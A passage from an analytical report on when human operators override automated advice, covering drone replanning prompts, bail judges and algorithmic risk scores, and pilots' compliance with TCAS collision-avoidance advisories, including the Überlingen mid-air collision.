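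An operator who replans early may still accept every plan, so replanning early overrides the planner's timing rather than its decisions. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), a follow-up to the 2010 experiment, reports that at least a third of the operators ignored the planner's prompts to replan. Those who cooperated with the planner performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who did not. About 35 per cent of participants said that the planner frustrated them, though these were not necessarily the operators who ignored the prompts.

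Replanning takes time away from identifying targets and requires the operator to switch attention between the two tasks. It can also be unnecessary, because the vehicles can handle small changes faster on their own than by waiting for a person. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly increase their own workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity.

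However, participants chose whether to follow the prompts, so the comparison does not prove that ignoring them caused the worse results. Those with video game experience cooperated more with the planner and performed better, but they may have been quicker at handling a screen full of moving symbols, which would help them whether or not they followed the prompts. Participants with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly.

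The evidence that replanning too often does harm is stronger, because the researchers themselves varied how often the prompts came, and more frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance. An operator who followed every 30-second prompt replanned very often, as did one who ignored the 120-second prompts and pressed the button at will. The benefit of following the prompts therefore depended on how well the researchers had timed them.

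### When operators choose the setting

Clare and colleagues then gave operators a dial that could set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31, about a third of them with military experience, each completed three 15-minute sessions. The dial started at a different setting in each session (30, 45 or 120 seconds), and the order varied. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions.

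| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial, out of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Median setting over the session | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Average setting at the end | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Standard deviation between operators in the actual time between replans | 6.5 s | 9.5 s | 13.0 s |

In the two rows of settings, the median leaves out sessions in which operators turned the prompts off at any point, and the final average leaves out sessions in which the prompts were off at the end.

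Operators tended to stay near the dial's starting value, which had a highly significant effect on the average setting (p < 0.001). Two operators' settings might therefore seem to reflect different preferences about how often to be prompted, even if each operator had only accepted a different default. Still, more than half of the operators in each condition moved the dial, and the gap between the average settings narrowed from 90 seconds to 22 seconds.

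The starting value also had no significant effect on how often, on average, operators actually replanned (p = 0.466). Its effect on the interval they chose was clearer. Operators could leave the dial alone and still replan at a different interval. Clare and colleagues write that the chosen interval matched the actual one closely, but the correlation was only 0.325, so people with the same setting often replanned at quite different intervals.

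An effect on actual replanning may still exist. The statistical test treated the 87 sessions as if 87 different people had completed them, although each person worked with all three starting values. Comparing each operator's sessions with one another would have removed differences between people and made a modest effect easier to detect.

The designer's choice of default did change how much the same 29 operators differed. The standard deviation in the actual time between replans was twice as large when prompts started at 120 seconds as when they started at 30. Frequent prompts led nearly everyone to replan quickly, while infrequent ones let some people replan often and others rarely. Operators may therefore have individual styles that don't show in a system that leaves little room for them.

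There were also signs of real preferences. One person finished all three sessions with the prompts turned off, and two never touched the dial in any session. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reported that operators favoured particular intervals whatever value they started from. This agrees with the 2012 paper if the intervals are how often people replanned, but not if they are where people set the dial. The best test would be whether those who replanned most often in one session also did so in the other two, but the 2012 paper does not report this.

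Letting operators choose the interval did not improve performance overall. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in sessions that started with a 30-second interval. They destroyed the largest number of hostile targets in sessions that started with a 45-second interval. The intervals they chose did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

It is hard to explain why the starting value affected results, since it changed neither the average rate of replanning nor how busy people were. The prompts themselves may have been distracting. The sessions also used different scenarios, and the paper doesn't report whether each scenario appeared equally often with each starting value. If not, the scenarios could account for part of the difference, although the researchers designed them to be similarly difficult.

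The dial did make workload more even. In the 2010 experiment, operators who were prompted more often were busier, but in 2012 operators were about equally busy whatever the starting value. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals (2019)* warns engineers that operators do not necessarily need as much or as little control as they want. The drone operators' choices seem to have kept their workload comfortable without making them better at the mission.

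### From students to trained staff

These participants were mostly young and had little experience of the systems. Clare and colleagues found no significant difference in how often "experienced" and "inexperienced" operators replanned. But "experienced" meant only that the operators had taken part in an earlier experiment at least a month before, and both groups had received about 30 minutes of practice. The signallers in Balfe's field study had at least five years' experience with their system, and studies with so little practice cannot show the effect of that much experience.

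Training for the simulated pasteurisation plant was longer. Jieun Lee's participants needed at least eight sessions and had to score 80 per cent before the experiment began. Three of the 12 still crashed the plant later. An employer would retrain or remove such operators, so the nine who remained are more like a working team than the original 12, although their mistakes could not spoil any real milk.

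Results from one group of students may not apply even to another group of students. Jieun Lee's participants used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's had, perhaps because people had become more accustomed to automation in the decades between the experiments. Trust depended mainly on the perceived competence of the automation in the original experiments, but in Lee's replication responsibility was the better predictor of trust in eight of the nine combinations of pump and display. Responsibility here means how well the pump performed the task it was designed to do in the system.

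This weakens the contrast Balfe and colleagues drew with the laboratory when they found that perceived competence did not separate their high and low interveners. The replication also does not show that responsibility matters more, because the two ratings were so closely correlated (0.79) that data from nine people could hardly separate their effects.

The frequency of faults also limits the comparison. Eight of those nine combinations contained an error in the pump, the display or both, so the student operators had many chances to learn how the automation failed. Automation in real workplaces usually fails much less often, so its operators have less evidence to correct a mistaken belief, and their initial attitudes might last longer than the students' did.

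In the laboratory, John Lee found, much as Muir and Moray did, that operators watched automation more when they distrusted it. The signallers' monitoring in the field showed no such link, perhaps because the study was small, or because professionals watch the screen as part of their job whether or not they trust the computer.

The rule about trust and self-confidence is more likely to carry over to working operators, since some signallers gave distrust as a reason for stepping in. However, it gives no simple prediction for trained staff, because years of practice can make them more confident in manual control, and so more likely to override, but can also teach them what the automation does well. If they stop practising by hand, they may remain confident after their skill has declined. To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to collect ratings of trust and self-confidence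 and measure actual manual performance in the same working operators.

How operators monitor a system may be more revealing than how often they intervene. In *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control*, people who monitored the pasteurisation plant differently during normal running also differed in how well they dealt with faults. This would be worth testing on trained staff, because an organisation can record their monitoring without waiting for the automation to fail.

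## Judges who depart from a risk score

The signallers and drone operators left no record of which overrides were right. Criminal courts provide some evidence, because they record whether a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that many American states use algorithms to predict this pretrial misconduct. The prediction is on file when a judge decides whether to release the defendant.

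Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated how well judges override risk scores in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 2023 working paper gives the detailed figures, and the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main results.

### From points to a recommendation

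The city's pretrial services agency gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It assigns points for factors such as age, past convictions, pending charges and being on probation or parole, and converts each total into a level from 1 to 6. Level 6 for a new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score. All other combinations lead to a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

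The judge sees a report with both levels, the recommendation and facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges and any concerns of the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. They can override the recommendation for any reason. An override is harsh if the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, and lenient if the judge releases someone it recommended detaining.

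| | Defendant released | Defendant detained |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm recommends release** | 28,208 | 3,784 (harsh override) |
| **Algorithm recommends detention** | 3,142 (lenient override) | 2,721 |

The override rate here is the share of recommendations that the judge does not follow. It was 12 per cent for recommendations to release, 54 per cent for recommendations to detain and 18 per cent overall. The paper does not report how override rates varied between judges, but their release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent. The algorithm recommended release in about 85 per cent of cases, so a judge who released 70 per cent must have made harsh overrides in at least 15 per cent of cases, and one who released 95 per cent must have made lenient overrides in at least 10 per cent. These two judges could have almost equal override rates even though they disagreed with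 the algorithm in opposite directions.

Whether a case counted as an override sometimes depended on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's decision. Judges often set money bail, which the algorithm never recommends, and Angelova and colleagues count defendants who could not pay it as detained. Of the people released by lenient override, 82 per cent were out on money bail.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

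Among defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation, 29 per cent committed misconduct, compared with 14 per cent of those released in line with it. The algorithm correctly rated the first group as riskier, but 71 per cent of them had no recorded misconduct.

There is no such figure for harsh overrides. A defendant in jail has no chance to skip court or commit a crime outside, so nobody can tell from the records whether detaining him was necessary.

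Researchers can't easily compare a judge with the algorithm, because the algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, and no one knows how those defendants would have behaved. Using only the defendants whom judges released could make the algorithm look better than it is, since judges may have detained the riskiest ones. Depending on what researchers assume, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98 per cent, if every detained defendant would have behaved well, to zero, if every one would have committed misconduct.

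Angelova and colleagues narrow this gap by using the way the court assigns cases. The court is open day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts, so the assignment of judges to people arrested at the same time and place is nearly random. Once the researchers adjust for the shift, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

If a judge released every defendant whose score fell at or below some cut-off, none of their outcomes would be missing, and their misconduct rate would be a good estimate for every other judge's defendants in the same range of scores. Few judges are that lenient at every cut-off. The researchers therefore plot each judge's release rate in this group against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a straight line through the 62 points and read off its value at 100 per cent release. The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for defendants whom the algorithm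 recommended releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants.

They repeat this at nine cut-offs. If the algorithm released only the 80 per cent of defendants with the lowest scores, for example, about 13 per cent of them would commit misconduct. Each judge can then be set against the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

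Both rates cover only released defendants. A judge who released 80 per cent of defendants and saw 16 per cent of them commit misconduct would have a difference of about 3 percentage points. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would have a difference of zero, however often she overrode it. The measure therefore separates how well a judge distinguishes defendants by risk from how readily she overrides the algorithm.

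### How many judges beat the algorithm

On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, which means that the people they detained were, on average, safer than the people they released.

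Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing every defendant would lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. But the number of defendants who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 arrested, because more of them would be free.

The comparison with the algorithm holds up much better than the comparison with chance when the researchers change their method or their definition of misconduct:

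| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every version, but the share who did worse than chance ranged from 14 to 92 per cent depending on the version. The evidence that most judges would do better by following the recommendation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most would do better by flipping a coin.

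The 90 per cent figure is an estimate rather than a count of judges. In the raw figures, 76 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers then corrected for luck by pulling each judge's result towards the average, which raised the share because the average judge did worse than the algorithm. The estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly be anything from almost none to about a fifth. Most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who those judges are.

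Differences in judges' performance persisted over time. Angelova and colleagues split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation in performance between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for noise. This is much stronger evidence of a lasting difference between operators than Balfe's team got from the three signallers they saw twice, though it concerns how well the judges overrode the algorithm rather than how often. It also doesn't show that the best judges in the earlier half beat the algorithm in the later one.

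In a separate study, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* His figure is lower, but the two results are compatible because his is a minimum and a judge can do worse than an algorithm just by being inconsistent.

### Override rate and override quality

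Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did, but the data don't rule out a modest one. Each extra percentage point in a judge's override rate was associated with a misconduct rate 0.2 points higher relative to the algorithm's, with a standard error of 0.12. If that estimate is right, a judge who overrode 10 points more often than a colleague would do 2 points worse, which is almost as much as the average judge's shortfall against the algorithm. Yet the override rate accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation between judges, so it would be a poor way to identify good judges. They also cite a 2018 study of hiring managers by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode more often made worse hires.

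Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges to see what else set the better ones apart. A judge counts as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90 per cent, so even someone with an 85 per cent chance of doing worse would qualify. The high-skill judges had fewer cases each, about 416 against 696 for the low-skill judges, and some may be in the high-skill group only because there was too little evidence to put them in the other. As a group, the high-skill judges still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

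High-skill and low-skill judges treated the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. They released similar shares of defendants at each risk score and put similar weight on prior arrests, drug charges and probation. They differed more over facts that the algorithm does not use. An out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9 percentage points with low-skill judges and by 3 points with high-skill judges, although it is a weak predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges gave less weight to violent charges and the pretrial officer's warnings, which predict it better.

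These habits explain only part of the gap. The researchers modeled the low-skill judges' decisions using everything they had coded in the reports, and the model accounted for about 1 of the 3.5 points. The other 2.5 came from decisions the model couldn't predict, which suggests that these judges were more inconsistent from case to case than consistently wrong.

Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case is almost no guide to the risk posed by the next defendant. Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, then returned to normal. Low-skill judges accounted for the fall, and high-skill judges hardly changed, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p =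 0.064). The low-skill judges had lowered their threshold for intervening without getting better at telling who was dangerous, as the extra detentions fell mostly on low-risk defendants and brought no detectable reduction in misconduct among those released.

Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers did worse, and the gap between their misconduct rates and the algorithm's was about 2.5 percentage points wider than for other judges. A New York City study of nearly 70,000 arraignments, described in Inquest, found that judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4 per cent more likely to order detention. That finding shows how strict these judges are, but not how well they choose whom to detain. In the mid-Atlantic city, former prosecutors did no worse than other judges.

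Angelova and colleagues conclude that high-skill judges make good use of information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race. But judges mostly decide from the report, so it is hard to see where they would have got much extra information. A model built from the facts in those reports did not reproduce the high-skill judges' advantage, though those judges may have noticed details that the researchers did not code.

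High-skill judges may also have changed how defendants behaved. They were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, a judge could get better results than the algorithm without predicting any better. The study can't separate skill at predicting behavior from skill at changing it, although the two call for different training.

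### Uneven uptake in Kentucky

A brief on Kentucky and Virginia (American Constitution Society, 2018) also found "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed risk-score recommendations. Reforms meant to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration in either state, because judges changed their decisions so little.

Recommendations can still sway a judge when the decision is close. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation for lenient bail made judges 50 per cent more likely to grant it, according to the 2024 version of the paper, or 30 to 40 per cent more likely, according to a later version. The algorithm's risk prediction was the same either way, so the judges were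 not responding to new information about the defendant.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release. Needless detention carries less risk of blame, because nobody finds out that it was needless. The judge also learns nothing about the algorithm from a needless detention, just as the laboratory operators learned nothing about the pump's automatic mode by running it by hand.

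Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A judge's override rate can therefore change as an election approaches, with little change in the quality of the decisions.

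A judge may also override recommendations more often for some defendants than for others, which an overall override rate would not show. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release.

### Is misconduct a fair test?

A judge may care about things other than misconduct, such as whether a defendant will lose a job or has children at home. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so general leniency did not count against anyone, but a judge who released risky defendants because they were parents could still have done worse. They checked for such preferences by repeating the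 analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and type of charge, and at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group. They did not report separate results for parents or for people with jobs, so the objection still has some force. It is much stronger in sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

The test may also be biased, because new arrests depend on police as well as defendants. If officers arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, both the score and the arrest record used to check it will overstate that group's risk. A judge who corrected for this would look worse than the algorithm. Biased arrests are unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because 76 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when measured by missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

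Handing decisions back to judges does not remove bias either. After the violent cases described above, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white ones. But among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, and these judges also tended to be the more accurate ones. Doubts about whether scores are legitimate also affect whether judges use them, the subject of *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024).

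Angelova and colleagues also compare judges who see the algorithm's score with the algorithm alone. They can't tell how the judges would have done without a score, because every judge had one. In a laboratory study cited by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, people with an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm. A field trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), could test this on working judges, because it gave the judge risk scores for a randomly chosen group of defendants and not for the others.

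### Advice and running machinery

Bail judges are only partly comparable to plant operators. A pump keeps running unless the operator intervenes, so an inattentive operator misses a fault by doing nothing. A judge has to make a decision before anything happens to the defendant, even if it is to follow the recommendation. The judges' errors are therefore mostly errors of judgement, and their results provide little evidence about whether people notice a failure in time.

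A risk algorithm's errors are also harder to identify than a pump's. A pump has failed if it doesn't deliver the requested flow, but a recommendation to release someone with a 10 per cent risk of misconduct can be sound even if that person is arrested the next week. Researchers can therefore judge such overrides only over many cases, and even several hundred cases per judge left the results for most individual judges uncertain.

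The algorithm's advantage may also be specific to this kind of work. Predicting misconduct means weighing the same few facts in the same way thousands of times, which a points system does unaffected by fatigue or alarm. Signallers sometimes step in to do what automatic route setting cannot, whereas most of the judges were making the same predictions the algorithm was built to make.

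## Pilots and collision-avoidance instructions

Two airline crews on a collision course depend on each other's actions, unlike bail judges deciding whether to set aside a risk score. The warning system in each cockpit gives an instruction meant to fit the one in the other aircraft, so a crew that obeys can be worse off if the other crew does not.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that works independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a mid-air collision, describes how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, TCAS recalculates how soon each aircraft will be closest and whether it will pass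 at a safe vertical distance.

At cruising height, a traffic advisory sounds when the two aircraft are 48 seconds from their closest point. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise control vertical speed. "Climb, climb" calls for a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, and the designers allow the pilot five seconds to begin. TCAS never instructs a pilot to turn.

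When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. In this section, an override is any failure to follow the advisory, whether the pilot does nothing, does too little or goes the other way.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a second screen and radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, and engineering work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe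 saw the danger and tried eleven times to reach the Zurich controller.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins ordering a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to climb; pilot begins to descend | TCAS advisory to descend; pilot begins to descend about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
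| 22 | | TCAS advisory to increase descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS advisory to increase climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly to the advisory. The Tupolev's crew had followed the controller, whose order came first and matched what they expected. The Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the control column forward when the advisory to climb sounded.

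The people in the Tupolev's cockpit drew different conclusions. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller had received no answer to his first order to descend, so he repeated it, which ended the discussion. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. At the last TCAS advisory, the copilot said again that the instruction was to climb. BFU judged that he was apparently the only one who had understood its importance.

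The collision happened about 1,100 feet below the height at which both aircraft had started. If either crew had stayed level while the other flew exactly as it did, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. Only one of the four combinations of obeying TCAS and obeying the controller led to a collision:

| | Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | Tupolev obeys the controller and descends |
|---|---|---|
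| **Boeing obeys TCAS and descends** | Aircraft separate | Collision |
| **Boeing stays at its cleared height** | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |

The Boeing's pilots were still right to comply, because they had no good reason to expect the Tupolev to descend. The controller could not warn them of the conflict because he did not know about either advisory. Nobody had yet activated the automatic link that would have sent advisories to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the radio channel was free, but the controller did not hear them. Each operator had only part of the information, and none could see that the instructions clashed. Railways can face the same hazard, as when train drivers responded differently to an order at Urda in October 2026.

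### Rules that pointed both ways

The rules in force in 2002 did not settle which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, said that manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory "must be avoided". But its operating procedures described TCAS indications as assistance for pilots, and said that nothing in the procedures should stop a commander from using their best judgement to resolve a conflict.

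The Tupolev's flight manual was no clearer. It described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. It listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation but prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but instructed pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. European training guidance from 1998 stated explicitly that pilots should follow the advisory in such a conflict.

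A careful reader could have worked out from these documents that descending was wrong, but the crew had about half a minute and a controller was urging them to hurry. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the systemic causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

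Training probably increased the difference between the two crews. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course that covered theory and practice in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS in its own airspace, so the airline's aircraft carried it only if they flew to regions that did. The BFU counted just 12 flights to those regions for the commander that year and four for the instructor.

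Controllers' instructions have also conflicted with TCAS on occasions other than that night. In the same month, Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described two airliners flying head-on at 7,000 feet. The controller, who was busy with another conflict, told one of the aircraft, a Boeing 737, to descend when the two were less than 5 nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the other aircraft to descend as well.

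### What radar shows about compliance

Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, used a year of radar data from the busy airspace over western and central Europe to measure how often pilots override advisories. Accident reports can't show this. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours. They examined those that lasted at least eight seconds, excluding a type that tells pilots only to avoid certain vertical speeds.

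They measured compliance in two ways, with very different results. The stricter method follows guidance from the airlines' association IATA, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that the advisory required. By this method, pilots followed 38 per cent of advisories and flew in the opposite direction to 34 per cent. The international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated both figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming.

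The 34 per cent figure is misleading. Most of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft was flying at the next level. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the expected rate (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity), the climb rate falls by about 1,450 feet a minute in the remaining three seconds. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, so the strict method is likely to record a correct response as an opposite one.

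Michalski and Drozdowski's second method allows for reaction time and for the aircraft's movement when the advisory began. A response is opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. Combining their figures for the two kinds of level-off advisory gives this picture after eight seconds:

| Response | Climb | Descend | Level off | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 30% | 34% | 63% | 55% |
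| Weak | 41% | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| None | 24% | 23% | 4% | 9% |
| Opposite | 3% | 4% | under 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Number of advisories | 148 | 122 | 759 | 1,029 |

The second method is more convincing for level-off advisories, but the other results are still not reassuring. Pilots fully followed only about a third of the advisories to climb or descend, and did nothing in almost a quarter of cases. Most pilots were still responding in the same way after 12 seconds as after eight.

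The figures are worse for aircraft in level flight, as both aircraft at Überlingen were when the advisories came. In the radar data, 38 level aircraft received an advisory to climb or descend. Two crews followed it, 11 responded weakly, 24 did not respond and one went the other way. The sample is small, and the study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight.

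An earlier Eurocontrol analysis of about 800 incidents found that a quarter of crews failed to respond correctly, including 8 per cent who did the opposite of what the advisory required, according to 50 Sky Shades. Estimates of opposite responses range from 1 to 34 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in counting, so the estimates can't show whether pilots have improved.

Suppose one crew receives an advisory to climb and another an advisory to descend, and each responds independently with the second method's shares in the table. About 74 per cent of crews move in the required direction, at least weakly, and 3 or 4 per cent move the opposite way. The chance that one crew complies while the other moves into its path would then be roughly 5 per cent, or one pair in 20.

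That estimate is based on only nine opposite responses. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because both crews may be talking to the same controller, whose late instruction can lead one of them to act against its advisory. A crew's opposite response also doesn't always cause a collision, since the aircraft may still pass at a safe horizontal distance.

There is even less evidence on how close the aircraft came. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. As one would expect, the average vertical gap for descend advisories was larger when pilots followed them (393 feet, five cases) than when they did not respond (250 feet, nine cases), and the gap was smallest in the single case of an opposite response (69 feet). Level-off advisories showed no consistent pattern, partly because the closest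 approach could come long after the advisory.

### Differences between crews

These figures don't identify individual pilots or airlines, so they can't show whether some pilots habitually override TCAS. The radar study recorded roughly one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 850 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. An airline would therefore have to rely on simulators to learn much about how one pilot responds to TCAS.

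Michalski and Drozdowski compared types of operation. By the second method, airline crews followed 59 per cent of advisories, cargo crews 51 per cent, military and other crews 41 per cent, and business-jet crews 40 per cent. The cargo figure is based on only 35 advisories, and the military and other figure on only 46. The gap between airlines and business jets is better supported, and it remains when only level-off advisories are counted (67 against 47 per cent). Crews of aircraft registered in the European safety agency's member countries did about as well as others.

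Embraer regional jet crews followed 72 per cent of advisories, one of the highest rates for any aircraft type, compared with 61 per cent for the Airbus A320 family and 30 per cent for Cessna business jets. But Embraer crews received mostly level-off advisories, which pilots follow more often. For level-off advisories alone, the gap between Embraer jets and the A320 family was much smaller, at 76 per cent against 73 per cent. Cessna crews still followed only 28 per cent, though that figure is based on just 36 advisories. Cockpit equipment, training and the kind of flying also vary with the aircraft, and their effects can't be separated from differences between pilots using radar data.

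Some crews had no advisory to follow because their system was in the wrong mode. TCAS has a setting that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, meant for conditions such as an engine failure. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, this setting was on in 696 for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake, though they could not exclude faulty equipment. Other aircraft can still receive advisories about an aircraft in this mode, but their crews have to make all the avoiding maneuvers.

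### A rule of precedence

The simplest remedy for conflicting instructions is to decide in advance which one takes priority. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* reports that pilots trained in the United States already put TCAS above the controller, and that ICAO now agrees. OPSGROUP, a membership group for people in flight operations, says ICAO now requires pilots to follow every resolution advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

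A rule that crews follow the controller over TCAS would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, provided that the Boeing's crew had stayed at their cleared altitude. Any priority rule that both crews follow removes the conflict between the controller and TCAS. Giving TCAS priority is the better choice, though, because it updates every second and gives both crews coordinated instructions at the same time. A controller has to notice the danger and then speak to each crew in turn, and in 2002 the Überlingen controller had spoken to only one of them.

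A rule does not guarantee that pilots will comply. In June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. According to a news summary of the Swiss investigation, reproduced in a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013), air traffic control had cleared one aircraft onto a dangerous path. One crew then followed its TCAS advisories at first, but abandoned them to follow the controller. The same conflict between TCAS and a controller had arisen at Überlingen nine years earlier.

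In experimental runs by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied for an average of 97 per cent of an advisory's duration, but fully in only 68 per cent of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. *TCAS RA Survey* found that training often left out the harder cases, with only about 30 per cent of it covering advisories that take an aircraft through the other's altitude. Pilots might reasonably fear such a manoeuvre more than staying at their current altitude.

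### Reversing or flying the manoeuvre automatically

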